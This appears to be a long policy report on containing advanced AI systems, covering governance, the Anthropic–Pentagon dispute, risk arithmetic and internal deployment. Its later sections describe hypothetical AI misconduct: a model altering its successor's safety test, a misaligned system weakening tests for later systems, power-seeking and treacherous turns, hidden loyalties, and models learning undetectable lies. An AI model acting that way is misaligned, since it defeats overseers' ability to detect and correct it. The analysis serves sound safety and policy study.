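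Chinese developers are much closer to the leading developers in ability than in computing power. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading models. Many of the best Chinese models have open weights, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks how far such models trail closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute, AISI, found that this gap had narrowed for hacking from 6–10 months to 4–7 months.

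| Model | Tested by | Ability | Months behind the leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | General | About 8 |
| Best open-weight models since January 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 on average |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

These comparisons leave out models that companies have not released, so the gap between the best American and Chinese systems may be larger or smaller. If it is about six months, American developers could all spend three months on containment and still be ahead of China. But a single American company cannot assume it has those three months, because its closest rivals are other American companies.

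### Reasons to contain in China

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could provoke one. People who want American companies to hurry usually assume that China is racing too.

China's government has an obvious reason to want containment, since the ruling party tolerates no rival centre of power and would be unlikely to welcome a machine it could not control. It could also impose limits on a developer such as DeepSeek, regardless of the founder's views on openness. However, its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public and exempt research and development within an organisation, so, like most Western rules, they affect release much more than internal use.

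The shortage of chips could make containment more or less likely. It slows Chinese developers, which gives everyone more time. But a company with few chips also gives up more when it uses some of them for safety. OpenAI's monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers, and a developer that is already months behind may decide it can't spare that much.

### Users of open weights and thieves

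People who download a model cannot be the first to control it, because somebody else has to train it. But they may be only months behind, and they decide what limits to keep. A hospital might run an open model on a computer with no internet connection, which is stricter than most commercial use. Other users will remove every limit they find. According to Epoch AI, the open model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks for roughly $1,000 each from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped. When CAISI and its British counterpart tested another open model, Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to break into systems.

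A government that stole the weights of the best American model could close the gap in a day. It would have the same model as the developer, although it might not be able to run nearly as many copies. If it ran the model only at Horinger, it would have about a fourteenth of the computing power of Colossus 2. Having fewer copies would matter a lot if the government wanted the model to do research, where thousands of copies can work at once, but less if it wanted to find one flaw in an electricity grid.

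Thieves have some reason to contain a stolen model, since a spy agency, for example, wants a tool that obeys it. But containing it would be hard for them, because they may not have the developer's monitoring software or its records of how the model misbehaved in training, and they can't ask the developer for help. They also know that the developer will soon have a better model, so they have an incentive to use the stolen one quickly.

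### Who can overrule whom in a company

In an ordinary company, the chief executive can overrule the staff, the board can dismiss the chief executive, and the shareholders elect the board. Several AI companies have changed this arrangement, some to protect safety and others to protect the founder.

OpenAI's experience in 2023 showed that a board with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive can't easily overrule him if the employees and the main investor take his side. In November of that year, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, and five days later Altman agreed to return. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The dispute was not about whether to contain a particular system, so a board might get more support from the staff if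 the danger were clear.

OpenAI reorganised in 2025, and a nonprofit foundation now appoints the company's directors. The foundation has a safety committee that can require precautions and halt the release of a model. The committee's power over how the company uses models internally is less clear. It also depends on the company's staff to tell it what a model can do.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has power over the company's leadership but no direct control over its models. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, the trustees would gradually gain the right to elect a majority of the board. They would lose no money if a delay lowered the share price, and they could appoint directors who would dismiss a reckless chief executive. But a dismissal would take time, and an engineer can give a model internet access in a few minutes. Anthropic also said in 2023 that a large enough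 majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The Trust is therefore a stronger check on a chief executive acting alone than on one supported by nearly all the investors.

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes, so the other shareholders cannot remove him. Elon Musk has long had the same power at SpaceX. A founder with this much control could contain a system for years despite complaints from investors. Chief executives at ordinary companies could not count on being able to do that. But nobody inside the company could stop such a founder from lifting the limits. Demis Hassabis has less power at Google DeepMind because he answers to the head of its parent company, Alphabet, whose two founders hold about half the votes. His support for a slower pace therefore does not settle what Google will do.

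### Decisions made in secret

Even a well-designed board cannot overrule a decision it doesn't know about. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argued in the LessWrong post *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that a company might build AGI and use it internally while hiding this from the public and much of its own staff. A small group would then judge whether the system was aligned and how much power to give it.

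Kokotajlo objects partly because a small group is more likely to be wrong. It would exclude most of the world's alignment experts, and those it included would have colleagues who already believed in the plan. Suppose that each of twelve insiders has an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing a flaw in the company's safety argument. The chance that at least one notices it is 46 per cent. If the company published the argument and a thousand outsiders each had only a 0.5 per cent chance, at least one would almost certainly notice. Real experts are not independent, because they share many assumptions, but this weakens the case for the insiders too, since they work in the same building for the same employer.

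He also objects that nobody gave these people the authority to decide this for everyone else. He proposes that companies be transparent about what their systems can do, what goals they are trying to give them and why they think the systems are safe.

Companies have a good reason to keep secrets, because rivals and thieves can read whatever they publish. But Kokotajlo's proposal doesn't require them to publish weights or training methods, and a company can explain its safety argument without them. By late 2026 the secrecy he feared was far from complete. More than two dozen people had discussed the companies' unreleased models with Axios, and Anthropic had let METR examine its research. These disclosures depended on people being willing to talk and a company being willing to admit outsiders, though, and frightened leaders might tighten a company's rules just when its decisions mattered most.

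### Anthropic and the Department of War

Governments may want a system with fewer limits than its developer thinks safe. This happened in 2026, when Anthropic refused to remove two restrictions on how the US military could use Claude. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the dispute in detail.

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a special version of Anthropic's Claude, in March 2025. Anthropic's contract allowed the department to use the model for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive hacking, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department ran the system, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these terms. Anthropic also could not directly see how the model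 was being used, so it relied on the department to follow the contract.

In autumn 2025 the department asked for a new contract that would permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the military to sabotage or spying. He warned that the department might instead get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs.

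Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth's department had relied on two different laws.

The courts disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. She found no good reason to think the company would sabotage its own model, and noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos. But she accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought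 Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in late November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

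In practice, Anthropic kept its two restrictions and lost the department as a customer. The department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June, according to MeriTalk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the rest of the classified work would soon follow. The department never got Claude without the restrictions, but it could get other models from competitors. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) used records obtained through a lawsuit to describe the military's close ties with OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as with Anthropic.

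Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defended the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He agreed that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. This concern is reasonable, because a commander who relies on a model needs to know that it won't refuse an order halfway through an operation. It is less convincing as a defence of the wider punishment, since the department could have dealt with the uncertainty by buying from someone else.

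The dispute concerned how people may use a model, not whether a misaligned one might escape. But it suggests that a developer that contained a system the military wanted would risk its government contracts and perhaps much of its other business. Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. If the threat of such losses added $1 billion to the $2 billion cost of containment in the first example of the decision rule, the threshold would rise from 0.8 to 1.2 per cent. This would change the decision only for a company already close to the threshold.

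The appeals court's reasoning could have a larger effect, because it lets the military treat a developer's safety restrictions as a defect in the product. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, warned that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A developer that expects to sell to the military may decide not to build in any restrictions.

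No court decided whether the government can use the Defense Production Act to make a company remove limits from its own model. That is the most important question the dispute left open, because if the government can, the department could have limits lifted without finding another supplier. Courts may also hesitate to interfere in wartime. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, citing the risk of judges managing how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

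### A single national project

If the government ran the leading project itself, it would not need to argue with suppliers. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

Supporters of a single national project have a good argument that it would reduce the competitive pressure against delay. In Gan's formula, each of three American companies and one equally capable Chinese company would accept another month of delay only if it reduced the cumulative hazard by about 12 per cent. With one American project and one Chinese rival, the figure falls to about 4 per cent, and with no rival it falls to 0.25 per cent. A national project would also have access to the government's best protection against spies, and one set of managers could impose the same containment on everybody.

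Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, examined the idea of merging the Western companies' AGI projects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They were unsure whether this would reduce racing overall, since it would end the race among the companies but might alarm China and intensify the race with it. They were also unsure whether it would improve security. The government could protect a single project better, but the government's rivals would try harder to steal from it.

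Hadshar and Davidson's main objection to a single project was that it would concentrate power. When several companies have similar systems, each limits what the others can do, and the government can regulate them all. The people running a single project would have no competitor of equal ability, and the government that was supposed to supervise them would also be their partner. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that centralising would be a mistake, and preferred to work on safeguards that would help with either one project or several.

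In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang opposed a Manhattan Project for a different reason. They argued that China would respond if the United States tried to build a weapon that could dominate it. China would see the huge data centres and could steal from the project, sabotage it or attack it. They thought the threat of retaliation could be useful if both countries accepted it. Each would know that if it made a bid for dominance, the other would disable its AI projects, first by hacking and if necessary by bombing. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and also proposed controls on chips and weights and investment in domestic chipmaking.

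Such a threat would give governments a reason to contain AI even if they didn't fear the system itself. A state could avoid sabotage by showing its rival that it was not training anything too powerful, but only if the rival could verify this. Cottier and Bye's work on Horinger shows that outsiders with commercial satellite images can find a large data centre and roughly estimate its capacity, though the top of the estimated range was almost four times the bottom. They could not see what the chips were computing. A country could mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for superintelligence and attack it, or miss a real bid that needed little computing power. Rendall and colleagues make the related point that the balance of power is harder to judge when nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles.

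A national project would probably be good at keeping a system away from outsiders, because governments have long experience with guarded buildings, isolated networks and security clearances. It is much less certain that the project would also limit its own use of the system. The Manhattan Project was extremely secret, and the US government used the bomb within weeks of the first test.

### Whether containment concentrates power

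Containing a very powerful system can be dangerous if it leaves only a few people in possession of it. Containment may keep the system from acting freely while those people use its answers against everyone else.

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar developed this concern in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to seize a country has always needed the help of many others. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the offices running, and a coup may fail if enough of them refuse. Advanced AI could do much of this work, so their refusal would matter less. The report identifies three main dangers:

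1. A leader could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him alone.
2. Someone who helps build a system could train it to have a hidden loyalty, which would remain when the army or the government later adopted it.
3. A small group could have exclusive access to abilities that are useful in a coup, such as planning, weapons design and hacking.

Restricted access directly increases the third danger. A sealed box offers only limited protection, because a battle plan or a program for breaking into a bank can pass through a text terminal. Better alignment doesn't help if it only makes the system do what its owner wants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore list the misuse of aligned AGI as a catastrophic risk separate from takeover by misaligned AGI.

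Some people conclude from this that developers should publish their systems' weights. Publication has risks of its own, and it might do little to prevent a coup, because a would-be dictator with a million chips would still have an enormous advantage over citizens with one graphics card each.

Davidson and his co-authors favour limits that also apply to the people in charge. A developer can train its models to refuse to help with a coup, even when the request comes from the chief executive, and can keep records that insiders cannot delete. It can let outside experts check the models for hidden loyalties. It can share powerful abilities with several institutions that monitor one another. A legislature and an auditor could use the same confined system as the president's staff, for example, without anyone publishing its weights.

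These measures work only if the leaders can't order someone to undo them. A company could require two independent bodies, such as its board and a government regulator, to approve any lifting of limits. Suppose each body would approve 10 per cent of dangerous requests and 90 per cent of justified ones. If their mistakes are independent, requiring both to approve would let through only 1 per cent of dangerous requests, but also only 81 per cent of justified ones. That seems a good trade-off when a mistake could be permanent, but a worse one in an emergency. Requiring both approvals achieves almost nothing if one person appoints both bodies.

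Both sides in the dispute over Claude worried about concentrated power. Anthropic wanted to prevent uses that could help a government control its own citizens, while Hegseth objected to a private company having a veto over the armed forces. An elected government has a better claim to make military decisions than a company does. But Anthropic's veto covered only its own model, and the department had other suppliers. If one company were far ahead of the rest, its refusal would be much closer to a real veto over national policy, and the government would have a much stronger reason to use the law to take the system.

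## How the choice changes the risk

Suppose the people who control an advanced AI system do decide to contain it. How much safer that makes everyone else depends on how dangerous the system is and how well the container works. A short formula separates these from the decision itself:

R = h × (1 − c × (1 − f))

R is the risk of catastrophe from one system, h is the chance that the system would cause a catastrophe if uncontained, c is the chance that its developer contains it, and f is the chance that containment fails. The formula is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the numbers that follow.

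Let h be 20 per cent and f 30 per cent. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the developer contains the system, the risk is 13 per cent. Raising that chance to 90 per cent cuts the risk to 7.4 per cent. If engineers also improve the container so that it fails only 10 per cent of the time, the risk falls to 3.8 per cent.

| Chance that the developer contains the system | Risk if containment fails 50% of the time | Risk if it fails 30% of the time | Risk if it fails 10% of the time |
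|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 13% | 11% |
| 70% | 13% | 10.2% | 7.4% |
| 90% | 11% | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 100% | 10% | 6% | 2% |

Readers who find 20 per cent too high for h can scale down all the figures in the table. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of when countries would accept a ban on superintelligence, uses 15 per cent for the chance of a catastrophic outcome, based on surveys of AI researchers. Using that value for h lowers every figure by a quarter. But the researchers surveyed probably assumed that developers would take some precautions, so their estimate for a completely uncontained system might be higher.

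### Better containers or more willing developers

Containment removes a share of the risk equal to c × (1 − f), where c is the chance that the developer uses a container and 1 − f is the chance that it holds. Raising the smaller of these by a percentage point therefore lowers the risk more than raising the larger. If the risk without containment is 20 per cent and half of developers use a container that holds 70 per cent of the time, persuading another tenth of developers to use it lowers the risk by 1.4 points, while making the container 10 points more reliable lowers it by 1 point. Once 90 per cent of developers use it, the same improvement in reliability lowers the risk by 1.8 points, which is more than persuading the remaining tenth would.

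Even a perfect container would leave a risk of 10 per cent if half of developers didn't use it. Greater willingness to use containment would also help little if containment usually failed. If it fails 95 per cent of the time, as it might with a superintelligent system, raising c from 50 to 90 per cent lowers the risk only from 19.5 to 19.1 per cent. Developers would affect the risk from such a system mainly by deciding whether to train it.

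In practice c and f depend on each other, because a half-hearted developer builds a weak box. Suppose that half of developers would contain their systems anyway, in boxes that fail 30 per cent of the time. A new law then leads another 40 per cent of developers to use containment, but they do the minimum and their boxes fail 70 per cent of the time. The risk falls to 10.6 per cent, rather than the 7.4 per cent it would reach if their boxes also failed only 30 per cent of the time. The law still helps, but less than the number of companies using containment would suggest.

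The risk also depends on which systems developers contain. The formula assumes that they are as likely to contain a harmless system as a dangerous one. If good tests lead them to contain 90 per cent of the dangerous systems and only 40 per cent of the harmless ones, they contain half of all systems and the risk falls to 7.4 per cent. If dangerous systems are good at appearing safe, developers might still contain half of all systems but only 20 per cent of the dangerous ones, and the risk would be 17.2 per cent.

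### More developers and more years

If three developers each have an independent 90 per cent chance of containing their system, the chance that at least one leaves its system uncontained is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent. With ten developers, it is 65 per cent. To keep that chance at 10 per cent with ten developers, each would need to be about 99 per cent likely to contain its system.

These are not the chances of a catastrophe, because an uncontained system might do no harm. The chance of a catastrophe depends on whether the systems are dangerous for the same reasons. Developers use similar training methods, so if one company's system has the wrong goals, the others' may well have them too. The table keeps h at 20 per cent and f at 30 per cent, and compares systems whose dangers are unrelated with systems that are either all dangerous or all harmless.

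| Number of developers | At least one does not contain | Catastrophe, if the dangers are unrelated | Catastrophe, if all the systems share the same danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 27% | 20.6% | 15% |
| 10 | 65% | 53.6% | 19.8% |

When the danger is shared, the risk cannot rise above 20 per cent, but with ten developers it gets very close. Containment then barely reduces the risk, even though nine out of ten developers use it, because at least one developer's containment nearly always fails and one dangerous system is enough to cause the harm.

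The chance of a release also grows over time. If a developer has a 10 per cent chance of releasing its system each year, it has a 41 per cent chance of doing so within five years. With three such developers, the chance that at least one releases its system in that time is 79 per cent. The yearly chance could rise as competitors catch up and customers grow impatient. But even temporary containment can be useful, because a release in the fifth year may be harmless if researchers have learned by then how to give the system the right goals.

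Developers watch one another closely, but all of this assumes that they decide independently. Suppose that each of three developers contains its system 90 per cent of the time. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one uncontained system is 27 per cent. If two always copy the third, the chance falls to 10 per cent, but in those cases all three systems are uncontained. If one uncontained system would do about as much harm as three, copying clearly reduces the expected harm.

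However, developers may copy each other's releases but not each other's restraint. In the online race experiment, players were more likely to take a risk after their rival had just taken one. If developers copy only releases, the chance of at least one release stays at 27 per cent, but the expected number of uncontained systems rises from 0.3 to 0.8.

If ten developers decide separately, and each has a 90 per cent chance of containing its system, the chance that at least one does not is 65 per cent. A common rule with a 90 per cent chance of holding would lower that to 10 per cent, but it would not make the containers more reliable. When each container has a 30 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one of ten fails is 97 per cent. With shared danger, the rule would then lower the risk of catastrophe only from 19.8 to 19.5 per cent. If each container had a 1 per cent chance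 of failing, the rule would lower the risk from 13.7 to 3.7 per cent. Rules that make everyone use containment therefore reduce the risk much more when the containers are very good, or when there are few systems to contain. Having fewer systems would also leave power over them in fewer hands.

### The unilateralist's curse

Developers could release a dangerous AI system even if none of them were greedy or reckless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who all want what is best for everyone but disagree about whether an action would do good. If each of them can take the action alone, it goes ahead if the most optimistic person thinks it would do good, even if everyone else disagrees.

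In their model, an action has a true value V, and each of N people estimates it with a random error. F(x) is the probability that an error is below x. If V is negative, the chance that a given person wrongly thinks the action worthwhile is

p = 1 − F(−V)

and the chance that at least one of the N people does so is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1. One person acting alone makes the mistake 16 per cent of the time. If each person in a group is equally careful, the chance that at least one of them makes it is about 50 per cent with four people and 82 per cent with ten.

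Bostrom and his co-authors give a historical example that resembles the publication of model weights. Until the late 1970s, apparently only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear policy. One group of idealists was enough to end the secrecy, though Bostrom and his co-authors say it may be too soon to judge whether this was a mistake.

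Rendall and colleagues apply the curse to AI because even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries trying to build artificial general intelligence, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects probably had no chance of building a leading system. The risk depends on how many developers can build a dangerous system at a given time, and that number grows as the technology gets cheaper.

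People who know about the curse can correct for it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high a person's estimate of an action's value should be before they act, for a case in which good and bad actions are equally common and the errors in people's estimates vary as much as the actions' true values. A person acting alone should go ahead if the estimate is above zero. When two people are each able to act, the threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations, and with four it is 1. A developer who thinks a release would be slightly beneficial should therefore hold back if several equally well-informed developers have looked at similar systems and decided not to release them. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the common belief that the curse affects every kind of agent.

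People can also agree to let the group decide. In 1974 American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until February 1975, when they agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar. The precedent is encouraging, though the microbiologists had much less money at stake than AI companies do.

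A majority vote would also remove the curse in the model, but it is unclear who should vote. Bostrom and his co-authors point out that limiting the vote to those able to act can bias it, because others may have given up that ability when they decided the action was a bad idea. People who think advanced AI is too dangerous to build usually don't start companies to build it, so a vote among AI developers would lean towards release. With national laws, the curse reappears among governments, because the country with the most optimistic view of a technology is the most likely to permit it.

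The same arithmetic can make restraint unlikely. If an agreement takes effect only when every developer joins, one refusal stops it. If ten developers each decide independently and each has a 90 per cent chance of joining, the chance that all ten join is only 35 per cent. An agreement that starts with most of the leading companies is easier to reach, but it leaves out the developers most likely to release a dangerous system.

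The LessWrong post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes the opposite view, and remarks that people often mention the curse to stop somebody from doing something. Bostrom and his co-authors take this kind of objection seriously. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Much scientific progress also came from people who ignored the majority. An AI company's employee who reveals that its leaders are hiding a dangerous system would also be acting alone, and might make everyone safer. So the curse is a reason for caution about irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights, but not a reason to obey the majority in everything.

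### Carlsmith's estimate

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the best-known attempt to estimate the risk when people can choose whether to use a system. Carlsmith considered systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, make plans, and understand how power over people would help them. He broke the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

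| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
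| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he wrote that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. He called the numbers unstable, and when he tried low and high values for each premise, the product ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent.

The fourth premise is his main one about deployment, and the third explains why people might be tempted. If better decisions halved the probability of the fourth premise, the total would also halve, to about 2.6 per cent, even without progress on alignment. If such systems are possible and people have strong incentives to build them, the other four premises imply a risk of about 10 per cent, which is roughly comparable with R. This figure already allows for people's caution, so it corresponds to R rather than h, but it covers every system deployed by 2070, whereas R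 covers only one.

Carlsmith does not expect people to deploy systems that obviously misbehave. A cleaning robot won't sell if engineers can't stop it from killing the family's cat. Developers also have strong reasons to avoid accidents. He cites the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which cost the company about $20 billion directly. He worries instead about systems that are very useful and pass their tests but would seek power in situations the tests did not cover.

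He thinks people might deploy such a system anyway because of mistaken beliefs, profit, competition, the wish to solve urgent problems, prestige, or the excitement of scientific discovery. They may also knowingly accept some misbehaviour because they expect to profit before it starts, or to correct it when it does. Each deployment may add so little risk that the decision seems reasonable, much as one more coal plant adds little to climate change. A misaligned system might also behave well until it is deployed, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

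Carlsmith illustrates how usefulness could tempt people to loosen containment with a thought experiment about chimpanzees engineered to be cleverer than people. The chimpanzees live in a laboratory and do intellectual work in exchange for food and entertainment. They can design vaccines and clean energy technology, but some would take power if they got the chance. He thinks people would find it increasingly hard to leave them in the laboratory during a pandemic. The example does not quite show that anyone would have to release them, because they could hand over a vaccine design without leaving. But people would soon want them to run the trials and manage the factories too, and each of those jobs would give them more influence over the outside world.

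### How internal use moves the danger

Carlsmith counts a system as deployed once it influences the real world, even if it does so only through people who carry out its instructions. By that definition, a developer can deploy a system without selling it to anyone.

Withholding a system from the public while using it inside the company reduces the risk from outsiders' use, but the risk from the company's own use remains and may grow. Suppose a system poses a 20 per cent risk, with 8 percentage points coming from outsiders' use and 12 from the developer's own. Keeping it from customers removes at most the 8 points. If the company then gives the system wider access, the internal risk might rise from 12 to 15 points, and the total would fall by at most a quarter.

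Customers may have no way to change the system they use, but Stix and colleagues warn that a company could let a system it uses internally read, alter and run its own weights, training process and monitoring tools, or those of its successor. Employees have a reason to want fewer safeguards, because safeguards often make a system less capable, and the company has less reason to insist on them because its reputation with customers is less at stake. Researchers also sometimes work with versions that have not been trained to refuse harmful requests, which companies do not offer to the public. Stix and colleagues' description, written in April 2025, was partly speculative because companies had published very little about how they used their own systems.

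*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a follow-up from Apollo Research, collected more figures that companies had published by late 2026. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, agents did 5.7 days of work for every day that a human researcher worked. People still set the general direction and decided whether to release a model.

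People check very little of this work themselves. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, which is one or two in every thousand. After more automated filtering, people read about 50, or around one transcript in a million. Nobody could read tens of millions of transcripts, so the monitors are supposed to choose the worst cases. Containment therefore depends almost entirely on the monitors, which are also AI systems.

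Pistillo and colleagues fear what they call a misalignment cycle, in which a misaligned system helps to train its successor, passes on its faults and weakens the tests that might have revealed them. To see how this could raise the risk, suppose that a system has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned if an aligned system helped to build it, and a 60 per cent chance if a misaligned one did. If the first system has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned, the second has a 15 per cent chance, the third 17.5 per cent, and later ones approach 20 per cent. Keeping each system from working on the next would hold the figure at 10 per cent. In the formula, a failure inside the company therefore raises h for every later system, including those it sells.

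How quickly people can correct an AI's changes matters as much as what the AI can access. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines loss of control in internal use by whether people can still limit, check, reverse or stop the changes an AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. Suppose Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, alters a safety test for its successor one night, and an engineer discovers this three weeks later. If the successor is still in a sandbox, the engineer can restore the test and run it again. If the successor passed the altered test and has spent two weeks writing code across the company, the discovery may come too late to prevent serious harm.

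### What containment buys

Containment gives a developer time, which is useful only if the developer learns something from it. Suppose again that there is a 20 per cent chance that a system is dangerous, and that its box fails 30 per cent of the time. The developer contains it for a year and then releases it unless tests have found a problem. In 6 per cent of cases the system is dangerous and gets out during the year. In another 14 per cent it is dangerous and the box holds. If the tests miss every dangerous system, the developer releases these too, and the total risk is still 20 per cent. If the tests catch half of the dangerous systems that are still contained, the total risk falls to 13 per cent, and if they catch nine in ten, it falls to 7.4 per cent.

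Containment also makes mistakes easier to correct. Carlsmith contrasts a laboratory that notices its system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, and shuts it down, with one whose system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. He expects weaker systems to provide warnings, and early warnings are the most useful because they give researchers more time to respond. But he doubts that warnings will be enough. A developer that punishes a system for lying may teach it to tell only lies that nobody will detect, which would stop the warnings without fixing the problem.

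### What containment may cost

A developer that overrates its tests will trust a contained system too much. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a system is dangerous and the tests catch nine dangerous systems in ten, a system that passes has a 2.4 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the tests catch only one in ten, the chance is 18.4 per cent. A developer that believes its tests catch nine in ten when they catch one in ten will release a system nearly as likely to be dangerous as it was before the tests.

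Complacency can also spread beyond the company. Rendall and colleagues compare AI with nuclear deterrence, where decades without a nuclear war have led governments to act as if deterrence will always work. Even a 1 per cent chance of failure each year means a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure over a century. A container that has held for three years may likewise have a small yearly chance of failing that nobody has noticed.

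Developers may also respond to a better container by building a more dangerous system. In the first example, raising c from 50 to 90 per cent lowered the risk from 13 to 7.4 per cent. If the developers then felt safe enough to train systems with an h of 35 per cent instead of 20, the risk would be back at 13 per cent. Gan's racing companies lost part of their safety gains in a similar way.

People also lose real benefits while a system is contained. If releasing it would save a million lives a year, a year of containment would mean a million more deaths, minus any the system could prevent while contained. But about eight billion people are alive, so a delay that lowered the risk of extinction by 0.0125 percentage points would save as many lives on average. Even if the system could prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year, a reduction of 0.75 points would be enough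 to offset a year's delay. The case for containment is therefore strong if the delay really lowers the risk of extinction, but much weaker if the worst likely outcome is a costly cyberattack or if other developers release similar systems anyway.

Finally, a contained system gets less scrutiny because outsiders can't test it. Developers can reduce this problem without releasing the system. Stix and colleagues recommend testing for hidden misaligned goals before internal use, giving access only to employees who need it, and sharing safety information with selected government agencies. They also recommend that each company agree on emergency plans with governments and have a board that oversees internal use.

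Pistillo and colleagues go further and propose a common reporting standard, so that governments could see how much research, checking and decision-making each company has handed to AI agents. At present each company chooses what to publish and how to measure it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) likewise argues for specific disclosures about systems that work on AI research, safety tests or the company's core infrastructure. Such reports would make it harder for a company to describe a system as contained while that system was helping to build the next one, though they would not let outsiders find faults in the system themselves.
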